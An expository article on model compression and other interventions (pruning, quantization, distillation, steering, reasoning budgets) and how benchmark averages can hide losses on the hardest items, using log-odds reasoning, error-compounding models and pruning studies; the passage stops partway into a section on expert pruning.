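# Model changes whose costs show only on the hardest test items

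## What does it mean to say that a change to a model is free?

Developers rarely run a large language model exactly as it came out of training. They shrink it to fit on cheaper hardware, or adjust how it runs so that it answers faster or behaves differently. A deliberate change like this is called an intervention, and the model before the change is called the baseline. To judge an intervention, developers usually run both versions on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and compare the average scores. If the averages are close, they tend to call the intervention free, because it saves memory, time or money without appearing to make the model less capable.

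Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a language model that the chipmaker NVIDIA released in August 2026, is a typical case. At full precision, its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, take up 66 gigabytes. NVIDIA also offers a 22-gigabyte version with up to four times the throughput, and writes that this version "preserves accuracy". On an index that combines several benchmarks, the full model scored 24.51 and the compressed one 24.05, or 23.94 after further training meant to recover the lost accuracy. Either drop is about 2 percent of the full model's score. Scores on individual tests changed by more, in both directions. Before the further training, the compressed model lost 2.4 points on a test of command-line work and gained 2.0 on a test of following instructions.

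This wording is standard in the industry. Red Hat, a software company that publishes compressed models, announced a smaller version of another NVIDIA model with "negligible impact" on its reasoning. Singh (2026) notes in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, an audit of such statements, that "negligible degradation" and "99.x% recovery" usually rest on a difference of a fraction of a point in average accuracy. Such a statement can be true, but its meaning for someone with difficult work to do depends on what the developers changed, how they scored it, and what they meant by "free".

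### Five kinds of intervention

Pruning deletes parts of a trained network. Engineers estimate how much the model's output depends on each weight or larger unit, such as a neuron or layer, and remove the ones that seem to matter least. Removing scattered weights leaves a matrix full of zeros, which saves time only on hardware that can skip them. Pruning whole units speeds up the model on any hardware because the remaining matrix is smaller. NVIDIA made the 9-billion-parameter Nemotron Nano 2 by narrowing the layers of a 12-billion-parameter model this way. According to Neurohive's *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2*, the network's main width fell from 5,120 channels to 4,480.

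Quantization keeps every weight but stores it less exactly. A weight normally occupies 16 bits; a 4-bit code can take at most sixteen values, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest one available. To limit the error, it gives each small group of weights its own scale factor. In NVFP4, the 4-bit format of the Lightning model, sixteen weights share one 8-bit scale, which brings the average storage to about 4.5 bits per weight. Red Hat (2026) puts the resulting storage at roughly a third of the 16-bit original. For the largest models, this reduction determines which hardware can hold them. *Exploring the Trade-Offs* (2025), a comparison of quantization methods, lists the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 at 810 gigabytes in 16 bits and 202.5 in 4. Quantized models also run faster, because the processor has fewer bits to fetch from memory for each word it produces. Clyburn (2026) writes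 in *LLM quantization guide* that almost every large language model now in production runs in quantized form.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In a common version, both models read the same text and assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. In another version, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote. The student is usually smaller, so the saving comes from running a small model instead of a large one, and the fair baseline is the teacher. Lightning was distilled from the larger Nemotron 3 Ultra, according to vLLM's deployment guide *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B A3B BF16*. NVIDIA's repair training was also distillation, with the full-precision model as the teacher and its quantized copy as the student. Interventions are often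 combined like this, which makes it harder to tell which of them caused a loss.

Activation steering changes a model's activations as it runs and leaves its weights alone. Activations are the long list of numbers that each layer of the network computes for a token. An engineer records them on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as honest and dishonest statements, and subtracts one average from the other to get a direction, v. While the model runs, the program replaces the activation h at a chosen layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the change. Steering requires no retraining and an operator can turn it off at any time, but it saves no memory. Its users want to change one behaviour, so calling steering free means claiming that nothing else changed.

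A reduced reasoning budget also leaves the weights unchanged, at least in its simplest form. Many current models write out their working in a reasoning trace before they answer. A trace can run to thousands of tokens, and each one adds time and expense. A developer can cap the trace's length or train the model to work with a shorter one. Nemotron Nano 2 combines both approaches. Red Hat describes a "thinking budget" that keeps the model from "overthinking", and *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), NVIDIA's technical report, lists "truncated (budgeted) training" among the stages of its fine-tuning.

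### How a benchmark score comes about

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, called items. The evaluator gives each item to the model and grades the output. Most models choose their words partly at random, so results can differ between attempts, and a careful evaluator runs each item several times. An item's pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed, so a model that solves an item in 5 of 20 attempts has a pass rate of 0.25 on that item. The benchmark score is the average pass rate over all items. When Red Hat (2025) tested quantized versions of DeepSeek's reasoning models, it drew 20 responses per question because single runs varied too much to give a reliable average.

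The grading method can change a score more than compression does. For a mathematics problem, a program has to find the final answer in the model's text and compare it with the key. Singh took one unmodified model's output on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and changed only the rule for finding the answer. Reported accuracy rose from 23.2 to 56.6 percent on the same output. This was one model on one task, and most evaluators use the same rule for both versions they compare. Even so, the same model's scores vary between test runs. NVIDIA's blog post lists the uncompressed Lightning at 37.13 on SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of repairing software, while the model card lists it at 39.33. That gap is more than four times the half-point change in the index.

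Developers of compressed models then combine several benchmark scores into one summary figure, often "recovery", which is the compressed model's score as a percentage of the baseline's. Red Hat reports recovery of about 99 percent for NVFP4 versions of models with 70 billion parameters or more, and roughly 95 to 98 percent for those with 7 to 14 billion. The choice of summary also affects the result. For the compressed Lightning before repair, NVIDIA's median recovery across tests is 99.24 percent, while recovery calculated from the composite index is 98.1 percent.

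Items also differ in the kind of answer they require. On a multiple-choice item, the model doesn't have to write anything. The evaluation software can compare the probabilities the model gives to each option and count the item as correct if the right option has the highest one. MMLU, a broad test of school and university knowledge, is often scored this way. Blind guessing scores about 25 percent when there are four options, so a score of 30 percent is barely better than chance. Guessing almost never works when the model must write out its answer, but one mistake partway through can make the final result wrong. An intervention that doesn't change how the model ranks four options may therefore still cause errors in a long derivation. Some tests combine the two formats by having the model write out its reasoning before it picks an option.

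### What makes an item hard

The oldest measure of difficulty is human judgment, such as a school grade, an expert's rating or the level of a competition. It is easy to understand and doesn't depend on any model. Another measure counts the steps in a worked solution, on the idea that each step is another chance to fail. A third uses the pass rate of the model under test, with a lower rate meaning the item is harder for that model.

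The remaining common measure fits a difficulty value to the results of many models at once. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, did this for six benchmarks with the public results of more than 4,000 models on each. They used the Rasch model, which educational testers developed for school examinations. It gives every test taker an ability θ and every item a difficulty β, and sets the probability of a correct answer at

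P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time. If its ability is 2 units higher, it succeeds 88 percent of the time, and if it is 2 units lower, 12 percent. The fitting procedure finds the abilities θ and difficulties β that best explain the record of right and wrong answers. The resulting order of items hardly changed when Kordi and colleagues refitted it with only a quarter of the models.

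These measures can disagree badly. One item in the study asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. The benchmark labels this a third-grade question, yet it falls in the hardest tenth for language models, and two models with about 70 billion parameters both got it wrong. A question about how a dam can harm a river is labeled eighth-grade but falls in the easiest tenth. The number of steps is no better as a general guide. On GSM8K, its rank correlation with fitted difficulty was 0.49, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it was −0.08. Some of that difference may arise because the MATH items all came from the top difficulty level and so could vary less in difficulty. But *RIDE* (2025), which ran 35 models on 2,000 mathematics problems, also found a correlation of only 0.34 between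 human ratings and the models' error rate.

To judge an intervention, a hard item is best defined as one with a low baseline pass rate, because the question is what a particular model has lost. A problem that is hard for a ten-year-old or for the average model on a leaderboard may be routine for that one. A weakness of this definition is that a wrong answer key also makes an item look hard. Kordi and colleagues checked for this and found five mislabelled questions in the hardest tenth of GSM8K, under 4 percent of that group. Results from studies that measure difficulty in another way need to be read with that difference in mind.

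### Three things "free" can mean

The most modest claim is that the average score has stayed the same. After more than half a million evaluations, Red Hat (2024) reported that its quantized models showed no discernible differences from the originals "on average". This claim is about the net change, the difference between the two models' average scores on the same items.

A much stronger claim is that the altered model gives the same result on every item. Churn measures this as the share of items whose result changes in either direction, and it can be large even when the net change is tiny. Singh compared two 4-bit versions of one model, made by different quantization methods, on 1,000 GSM8K items. Their scores were only 0.58 points apart, but 9.1 percent of the items went from right to wrong and 8.5 percent went from wrong to right. In a larger collection of public results, mostly comparisons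 of a quantized model with its original, Singh found 145 cases where the two scores were identical, and in 128 of them some items had still changed. Churn doesn't prove harm, because a model that samples its answers will also change its results on some items from one run to the next. But it does show that equal scores are weak evidence that a model is unchanged.

For people who use a model near its limits, the most important claim is that it can still do the hardest work it could do before. Identical results on every item would guarantee this for the items tested, but an unchanged average would not, because gains or steady results on easy items can hide losses on hard ones. High churn doesn't rule it out either, because hard items may flip to right as often as to wrong.

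Published scores are mixed on whether model changes do the most damage on the hardest work. In NVIDIA's (2026) model card for the compressed Lightning, the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU, falls from 81.94 to 81.62. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, it falls by about a tenth, from 11.72 to 10.47. But on a set of banking tasks where the baseline did even worse, the score rose from 9.28 to 9.48. For a smaller model stored in 8 bits, NVIDIA reports no loss on the easier of two mathematics tests and a fall from 78.5 to 76.3 on the harder one, AIME 2025. AIME 2025 has only thirty problems, so that fall is less than one problem. *Exploring the Trade-Offs* tested models from 1 to 405 billion parameters on 13 datasets and found that hard tasks did not always suffer the largest losses. All of these figures are averages over whole benchmarks, each of which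 mixes items the baseline nearly always solves with items it almost never does. The remaining sections test the claim about the hardest work, one kind of intervention at a time.

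## How can an average score hide a loss on hard problems?

### Easy items outnumber hard ones

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, and a model solves 900 easy ones 98 percent of the time and 100 hard ones 40 percent of the time. Its average is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 40, or 92.2 percent. If an intervention lowers the pass rate on the hard items to 30 percent and doesn't change it on the easy ones, the average falls to 91.2 percent. A developer could report that the model recovers 98.9 percent of its original average, even though it now solves a quarter fewer hard items.

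The loss is diluted because hard items move the average only in proportion to their share of the benchmark, here one tenth. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that accuracy counts every question equally, whether nearly all models can answer it or only a few. Dilution is weaker where hard items are common. In *CurveShift* (2026), Meng, Wang and colleagues assembled results on 1,055 programming problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, 350 of them labeled "hard". A ten-point loss on those 350 would lower the average by 3.3 points, which a developer is more likely to notice.

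Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, although it concerned bias, not difficulty. They tested whether a Llama model preferred stereotypical answers about people's occupations. After they pruned half its weights, this preference fell by 2.2 points overall but by 53.1 points on the items about secretaries (95 percent interval 14 to 78). A small group of items barely affects the average and is hard to measure on its own. Gains on some items can also offset losses on others in the average.

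### Scores flatten near 100 percent and near zero

In the example above, the intervention touched only the hard items. Now suppose it weakens the model equally everywhere. The Rasch model from the previous section gives "equally" an exact meaning. With P for the pass rate, its formula is equivalent to

ln(P / (1 − P)) = ability − difficulty.

The left side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. A pass rate of 50 percent has log-odds of 0, while 98 percent has 3.89 and 2 percent has −3.89. If ability falls by 0.3, the log-odds of every item fall by 0.3, however hard the item is. The pass rates fall by very different amounts:

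| Baseline pass rate | Pass rate after the loss | Points lost | Share of solves lost | Increase in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 97.3% | 0.7 | 0.7% | 34% |
| 80% | 74.8% | 5.2 | 6.5% | 26% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 7.4 | 15% | 15% |
| 20% | 15.6% | 4.4 | 22% | 5.5% |
| 2% | 1.5% | 0.5 | 26% | 0.5% |

The absolute loss, in percentage points, is largest on frontier items, which the baseline solves about half the time. It is smaller on easier and harder items because a pass rate near 100 percent or zero has little room to change. The relative loss, which is the share of earlier solves that disappear, keeps growing as items get harder. The proportional increase in failures is largest on the easiest items and shrinks as items get harder.

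The hardest items in the table lost the fewest points but the largest share of their solves, so whether hard items lost the most depends on the measure. Both measures are correct, and which one matters depends on the work. A mathematician who hopes for an occasional proof cares that the model finds a quarter fewer proofs, while a company that sends it a million easy requests cares that failures have risen from 20,000 to about 26,800.

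Random guessing on four-option multiple-choice items scores 25 percent on average. If a model scores 30 percent on a group of these items and an intervention leaves it able only to guess, its score drops by just about five points. It keeps about 83 percent of its original score even though it can no longer answer the items better than chance.

Psychologists faced the same problem decades ago. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, considered memory experiments in which one group seems to forget faster than another. Whether it really does depends on how the information in memory translates into the chance of a correct answer, which researchers seldom know. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, explain the difficulty with a 100-kilometre drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 kilometres an hour saves 30 minutes, but the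 same increase from 60 to 70 saves only about 14.

Loftus argues that only a crossover holds on every scale. For a model, that would mean easy items improving while hard items get worse. A comparison that starts from equal pass rates also holds on any scale. If long and short problems both begin at 60 percent and the long ones end lower, the long ones lost more. In most other cases, an evaluator has to choose a scale and defend it. Log-odds are a reasonable choice because they have no ceiling or floor, and because assuming an equal loss in log-odds gives a definite prediction to test.

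### Damage beyond a uniform loss

Meng and colleagues applied this kind of prediction to gains, where the arithmetic is the same. They used data from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, usually with software tools.) The tasks range from under a minute of human working time to more than four hours, and progress seemed to have moved from the shortest to the longest. Among models released before September 2024, success rose by about 10 points a year on the shortest tasks and by 0.3 on the longest. Among later models, success hardly improved on the shortest tasks but rose by 21 points a year on the longest.

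Much of that shift appears even if a single ability rises steadily and nothing else changes. Meng and colleagues fitted a Rasch model with one rising ability, and it predicted gains of 2 points a year on the shortest tasks and 12.9 on the longest. It also correctly predicted that tasks of 15 to 60 minutes would improve fastest. As ability rose, scores on the short tasks reached their maximum, while scores on the longer ones began to rise from near zero. Only the gap between the predicted 12.9 points and the observed 21 on the longest tasks remained unexplained.

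To study that remainder, Meng and colleagues estimated each model's ability from easy and medium programming problems alone. They held those estimates fixed and checked whether newer models did better on hard problems than the estimates predicted. The newer models did better by about 0.40 in log-odds, enough to raise a pass rate of 18 percent to about 25 percent. The uncertainty interval was 0.16 to 0.67 when they resampled the problems, but it included zero when they resampled whole model families, of which there were only eleven.

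The same procedure works for an intervention. Suppose medium items fall from 60 to 53 percent, a loss of about 0.29 in log-odds. A uniform loss of that size would take hard items from 20 percent to about 16. If hard items do fall to 16, the damage isn't concentrated on them, even though they have lost a larger share of their solves. If they fall to 10, they have lost a further 0.5 or so in log-odds, which is the sign of damage concentrated on hard items. The dilution example also shows concentrated damage. Its hard items fell from 40 to 30 percent, a loss of 0.44 in log-odds. The same loss on the easy items would have lowered their score by 1.1 points, or about ten solves in 900. Only those ten solves distinguish a uniform loss from one confined to hard items, so the easy score has to be precise.

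The test could mislead if some items respond more sharply than others to a change in ability, because the Rasch model assumes they all respond equally. A common extension, described in *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026), gives each item its own sharpness, or discrimination. If the hard items have a discrimination of 1.5 and the others have 1, an ability loss of 0.3 lowers the hard items' log-odds by 0.45, even with no damage specific to them. Meng and colleagues couldn't reliably estimate the discrimination and the extra gain together, because either could account for the same results, so they repeated the analysis with several fixed values of discrimination. The extra gain was 0.74 at a discrimination of 0.83, their best estimate, and disappeared at about 1.22.

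The test also assumes that one number describes a model's ability, but models differ in which kinds of items they do well on. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions* adds a term for these differences. An intervention that damages arithmetic will appear to damage performance on hard items in general if the hard items contain more arithmetic.

Compression can also remove a smaller share of correct answers on hard questions than on easy ones. A clear example comes from PopQA, a set of factual questions sorted by how well known their subjects are, on which Wu and colleagues tested three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. The uncompressed models were about 30 points more accurate on the best-known subjects than on the rest, so an equal drop in points would have removed a larger share of the correct answers on rare facts. Instead, rare facts lost a smaller share than popular ones in almost every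 combination of model and compression method. When pruning removed a fixed number of weights from every small block, the share of accuracy retained was 23 to 40 points higher on rare facts than on the whole test, and 4 to 14 points lower on popular facts. The difference was much smaller for 4-bit quantization, and the ordering was less consistent on a second set of questions. Some of the correct answers on rare facts may also have been lucky guesses, which a compressed model can still make.

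### Small errors add up over long tasks

Dilution and ceilings affect how a loss appears in the score, but long problems can also make the loss itself larger. Suppose a task takes n steps, the model gets each step right independently with probability p, and any mistake makes the final result wrong. The chance of success is then pⁿ. If a change to the model lowers p from 99.9 to 99.8 percent, success on a ten-step task falls from 99.0 to 98.0 percent. On a thousand-step task, it falls from 36.8 to 13.5 percent, a drop of nearly two thirds.

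The loss in log-odds is larger on the longer task, at about 1.3 for a thousand steps and about 0.7 for ten. If errors compound in this way, the test in the previous section should find a larger loss on long items than on short ones.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a model gets each step right with probability p, the longest task it completes with probability s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For an even chance of success, that is 693 steps at 99.9 percent reliability per step and 346 at 99.8 percent, so doubling the error rate halves the length.

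Sinha and colleagues state the formula's assumptions: every step is equally reliable, errors are independent, and the model never corrects one. They then tested whether real models behave this way. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to words, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet by the fifteenth turn, even the best model in this experiment, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model answering without a reasoning trace, had made an error in more than half its runs.

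The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation history so that a chosen proportion of the model's earlier totals were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more the model made at turn 100. Larger models were no less prone to this. Qwen models that wrote a reasoning trace before each answer were not affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Whether an early error leads to more errors therefore depends partly on the reasoning that some interventions cut short.

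Other controlled experiments also found that reliability is not constant. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that the error rate rises with the number of steps and that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at the next more likely. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) ran nine models on four synthetic tasks and found that the constant-reliability formula, pⁿ, fit the decline better than two simpler curves in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But average accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third of a long run to 44 percent in the last third. In a task that required following a hidden chain of links, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded in 87 percent of eight-link runs but only 13 percent of sixteen-link runs, where a constant error rate would have given 76 percent. These results are rough, since one smaller model did better with sixteen links than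 with four, and Mittal's models were well behind the frontier by 2026.

### Do errors compound in realistic work?

Data from realistic tasks are harder to interpret. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR study, found that the task length agents can complete 80 percent of the time is four to six times shorter than the length they can complete half the time. If the risk of failure were constant per minute of human work, it would be about three times shorter. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed such a constant risk as the simplest explanation of the METR data. Ord withdrew that explanation in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), because a new analysis by Gus Hamilton had convinced him that the risk falls as a task proceeds.

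Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows why we can't tell from the curve of success against task length whether the risk per step changes within a task. Suppose half of all tasks have a 1 percent risk of failure per step and the other half have a 10 percent risk. About 37 percent of runs fail in the first ten steps, but only 25 percent of the survivors fail in the next ten. The risk seems to fall, although it is constant within every task, because more of the runs on the riskier tasks have already failed.

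Repeated runs of the same task can separate the two explanations. If tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, two runs of one task will usually end the same way, so the amount of agreement shows how much the tasks differ. Using this method, Zhao found no evidence in METR's data that risk declines within a task. For five frontier models in the earlier of two data releases, the results suggested that risk rises at least part of the time. In the later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human working times. The method requires assumptions that the data can't confirm, including that a long task behaves like a short one continued for longer.

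A model can make a mistake and still reach the right answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers planted errors in models' reasoning traces and let the models continue. The models corrected the error in 27 percent of cases, reached the right answer without mentioning it in another 45 percent, and gave a wrong answer in the remaining 28 percent. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that most words in a long output carry almost no risk and that errors concentrate at a few decisive points, so if the chance of success is modeled as pⁿ, n should be much smaller than the length of the text. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that recovered from all their errors finished more tasks, but those that recovered from only some did about as badly as those that recovered from none.

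If a model catches and corrects 90 percent of its mistakes, an error rate of 0.1 percent per step acts like 0.01 percent, and success on a thousand-step task rises from 36.8 to 90.5 percent. Doubling the error rate then lowers success to 81.9 percent, a much smaller drop than without correction. Reducing the share of mistakes caught from 90 to 80 percent, with the original error rate unchanged, also lowers success to 81.9 percent, but a test of single steps would not detect this change.

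Most of these experiments compare models or task lengths, and few compare one model before and after an intervention. *The Quantization Trap* (2026) does, and presents its result as proof that quantization errors compound. It sorts the GSM8K word problems by the number of steps in their solutions. On problems of one or two steps, 4-bit quantization lowered a model's score by 4.0 points, or 6.9 percent of its correct answers. On problems of three or four steps, it lowered the score by 5.0 points, or 11.6 percent. These figures imply baseline scores of about 58 and 43 percent. A uniform loss that took 4.0 points from the shorter problems would take about 3.9 from the longer ones, or 9 percent of their correct answers. Compounding is therefore needed to explain only about one point, which is too small a difference to establish with the roughly 1,080 problems in the two groups. Beyond four steps,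 the baseline scored below 21 percent, too low to show how quantization affected those problems.

*Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) reports experiments that simulated quantization while fine-tuning a model on multi-step problems. The model made larger errors at each step, but the errors grew far less from one step to the next, and overall performance improved. A higher error rate on single steps is therefore not enough to predict a loss on long problems. The result doesn't show that quantizing a finished model is harmless, because this model was trained with the rounding in place.

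## What does pruning take away first?

### Images that pruned classifiers get wrong

The idea that compression makes a model fail first on the hardest cases comes from image recognition. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained networks to name the object in a photograph and removed 30 to 90 percent of the weights during training, always choosing those closest to zero. Even unpruned networks disagree about some images if they start training from different random weights, so the researchers trained 30 unpruned networks and another 30 at each level of pruning, and found the label that each group gave most often to each image. They called an image a "pruning identified exemplar", or PIE, if a pruned group's most common label differed from the unpruned group's.

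On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, removing half the weights lowered average accuracy from 76.7 to 75.9 percent. Removing 90 percent lowered it to 72.6 percent, and about a tenth of the test images were then PIEs. Unpruned networks labelled 40 percent of these images correctly, compared with 81 percent of the others. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to examine 1,230 images without telling them which were PIEs. Among the PIEs, 44 percent required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, and 20 percent had a wrong or inadequate label. Each figure was 9 percent for the other images. Part of what the pruned networks lost was therefore agreement with faulty labels.

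The method makes PIEs look hard. When the two groups of models give an image different labels, at most one can be right, so at least one group must do badly on these images. PIEs also include a good deal of noise. Storing the weights in 16 bits instead of 32 hardly changed average accuracy, yet it produced 2,019 PIEs, almost as many as removing half the weights (2,193). Only heavier pruning produced clearly more, with 5,136 PIEs when 90 percent of the weights were removed. The evidence from whole categories is stronger. After half the weights were removed, accuracy in 170 of the 1,000 categories changed significantly more or less than the average, compared with about 50 expected by chance.

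In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) examined whether such losses fall on particular groups of people. They trained networks to detect blond hair in photographs of celebrities, using a training set in which only 0.85 percent of the images showed blond men. Removing 95 percent of the weights lowered accuracy from 94.7 to 93.4 percent. The rate at which the networks wrongly labelled men as blond rose by half, compared with 6 percent for everyone else. The increases were closer in percentage points, about 0.46 for men and 0.26 for everyone else, because the unpruned networks had rarely made this mistake about men. Pruned networks also missed more people who were blond. Unpruned networks recognised 37 percent of blond men and 81 percent of other blond people, and pruning made these rates fall by 5.3 and 7.7 points. The drop for men was smaller in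 points but larger relative to their starting rate, at 14 percent compared with under 10 percent for the others.

These older experiments used small networks that gave each image one label and never had to work through a problem in steps. They showed that pruning can harm some cases more than others while the average score stays steady, but not that the same kinds of cases suffer in a language model.

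### The junk DNA hypothesis

Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023), in *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, brought the idea to language models. The name refers to stretches of the genome that biologists once thought useless. Yin and colleagues argue that a model's smallest weights look equally dispensable but hold knowledge that difficult tasks require. As a developer removes more of them, the hardest tasks should suffer first and easier ones later. To test this, they varied difficulty in six ways:

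| What they varied | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples for the task | All of them | A small sample |
| Options in a multiple-choice question | Two | Four |
| Text supplied with the question | A short extract around the answer | A whole document, or none |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Five | None |
| Gap between human and model scores on a task | Small | Large |
| Form of the answer | Choosing an option | Writing out a fact |

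In most of the tests, Yin and colleagues pruned Vicuna, a language model with 7 or 13 billion parameters, without retraining it. They measured the damage as a normalised drop, (f_p − f_d) / f_d, where f_d is the model's score before pruning and f_p is its score after. In all six settings, the model lost a larger share of its score on harder versions. The pattern also appeared with SparseGPT and Wanda, two pruning methods that use more than a weight's size to determine whether to remove it. It did not appear clearly with quantization.

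The normalised drop is a problematic measure here because a uniform loss of ability removes a larger share of correct answers from harder tasks, as the previous section showed. Yin and colleagues ranked three tasks by the gap between human and model scores, and the unpruned Vicuna scored 78.4, 59.7 and 36.4 percent on them. A uniform loss of 0.3 in log-odds would produce normalised drops of 7, 12 and 18 percent, which is the order the hypothesis predicts. In percentage points, the losses would be 5.5, 7.4 and 6.6, which do not rise steadily.

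Changing the number of options creates a similar problem. Suppose a model reliably answers 40 percent of the questions correctly and picks at random on the rest. It will score 70 percent with two options and 55 percent with four. If pruning reduces the 40 percent to 30, the scores fall to 65 and 47.5 percent, which are normalised drops of 7 and 14 percent. The normalised drop is about twice as large with four options, although pruning affected the same share of questions in both cases.

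One of the results is stronger evidence because it compares a loss with no loss, a difference that no change of scale could remove. With five worked examples in the prompt, Vicuna's score on MMLU didn't fall until Yin and colleagues had removed more than 14 percent of the weights. With no examples, it fell earlier. But worked examples also show a model how to format its answer, so pruning may have damaged the model's ability to produce the right format rather than its knowledge. Also, none of the six settings sorted individual questions by how often the unpruned model solved them, which is necessary to support a claim about hard items.

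Yin and colleagues also describe the damage as irreversible. They pruned RoBERTa, a small language model, then trained it further on particular tasks while letting the missing weights grow back. It still scored below a model that had kept its small weights. A third version, which kept those weights but froze them, did as well as the fully trainable model, even with 70 percent of its weights frozen on the harder tasks. Evidently, the values learned in the original training mattered more than the freedom to change them. These results are good evidence that a short course of training doesn't replace what pruning removes, but weak evidence that no amount of training could.

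### Removing whole layers breaks arithmetic and code

Later work suggests that the loss from pruning depends on the kind of task as much as on its difficulty. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed about a quarter of the layers from four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, then retrained each pruned model on answers generated by its unpruned version (*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*). In the best case, Llama 3.1 kept 90 percent of its average score on seven multiple-choice tests, but only 63 percent on four tests that required written output.

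The unpruned Llama solved 79 percent of the GSM8K word problems and about 68 percent of the MMLU questions, so GSM8K was, if anything, the easier test for it. After pruning and retraining, its GSM8K score was 19 points lower and its MMLU score only about 1 point lower. The GSM8K drop was also larger as a share of the original score and in log-odds, so the gap isn't a product of the scale.

To find the cause, Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers and looked at the errors. Some pruned models wrote fluent text and set up a problem correctly, then got the arithmetic wrong. One multiplied 32 by 6 and wrote 364. The researchers tested arithmetic alone with 200 problems, such as (7 + 5) − 6, that needed only a one-digit answer. With a quarter of the layers removed, accuracy averaged 29 percent across three models. Retraining raised Llama's accuracy to about 50 percent, compared with 60 percent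 before pruning. In code, pruned models often failed to close brackets or used variables they had never defined. Models could mostly still summarize news articles after losing a single layer, so the length of the output alone did not explain the errors.

Single-digit arithmetic is easy, but a long solution uses it many times, so errors in it can compound.

Further training recovered only part of the lost performance. When Shrestha and colleagues trained all the remaining weights on GSM8K-style problems, Llama rose from 0.9 percent after pruning to 51.5 percent, but it had scored 79.3 percent originally. Qwen2.5 reached 65.2 percent, down from 89.4 before pruning, and Mistral reached 11.3, down from 46.1. They also tested Minitron, a published model that keeps half of Llama 3.1's layers and was trained by distillation on about 94 billion tokens, and found it still poor at simple arithmetic.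 Its developers report better results after further stages of training, and Shrestha and colleagues don't claim that full recovery is impossible. Milder pruning did less damage. With only two layers removed, two of the models kept roughly 85 to 90 percent of their performance and ran 10 to 15 percent faster.

### Answers a model can pick but no longer write

Part of the difference between multiple-choice and written tests may come from the answer format alone. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Benchmark Illusion*. They used Wanda to remove half the weights of Qwen3-8B, then gave it short passages in nine languages and asked a question about each. The model answered the same questions in two separate tests, once in writing and once by choosing from four options.

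Wen and colleagues then took only the questions that the unpruned model had got right in both formats, and measured the share that the pruned model still got right by multiple choice but not in writing. This dissociation rate was 12 percent in English, 34 in Russian, 35 in Arabic, 39 in Swahili and 50 in Bengali. Lucky guesses can't explain these rates, because a model that had lost the answers would pick a wrong option three times in four. Most of the failures would then appear in both formats, but few did.

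Pruning had usually moved the right answer only slightly down the model's ranking. The answer's first token had a median rank of 3.5 on these questions, but a model that always writes its most probable token misses any answer whose first token isn't ranked first. Under that rule, accuracy on a smaller set of questions fell from 46.9 to 37.8 percent after pruning. When Wen and colleagues instead sampled ten answers to each question, at least one was right for 57.0 percent of questions before pruning and 56.3 percent after. This helps only users who can tell which of the ten answers is right.

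Some of the failures are also milder than the grading suggests. The unpruned model dated the discovery of the Azores to "Around 1427" and the pruned one to "the 15th century", which the grader marked wrong although it is true. Adding one worked example to the prompt cut the gap between the two models' Swahili scores from 23.5 points to 5.5. This supports the suspicion that Yin and colleagues' prompts without examples tested format as well as knowledge.

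The effect also appeared in Mistral and Phi-3, with overall dissociation rates of 39 and 50 percent. But in the smaller Qwen3 models, multiple-choice scores fell at least as much as written ones, so those models seem to have lost the answers themselves. All of these tests used heavy pruning and no retraining. They show that a multiple-choice score can miss new failures on questions the model used to answer, whether or not those questions were hard.

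### Pruning experts

Many of the largest models now use a mixture-of-experts design, which allows a different kind of pruning. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for every token. The computer does little work per token but must keep all the experts in memory, so removing some of them saves memory.

Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, developed a widely used way of choosing which ones to remove. They run the model on sample text and record two numbers each time the router uses an expert: the weight g that the router gives it, and the size ‖f‖ of its output. The expert's score is

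average of g × ‖f‖, over the tokens that the router sends to it.

REAP then deletes the experts with the lowest scores, without retraining. Because each score is an average over only the tokens routed to that expert, an expert that the router uses rarely but weights heavily can survive. A ranking by frequency of use would discard it.

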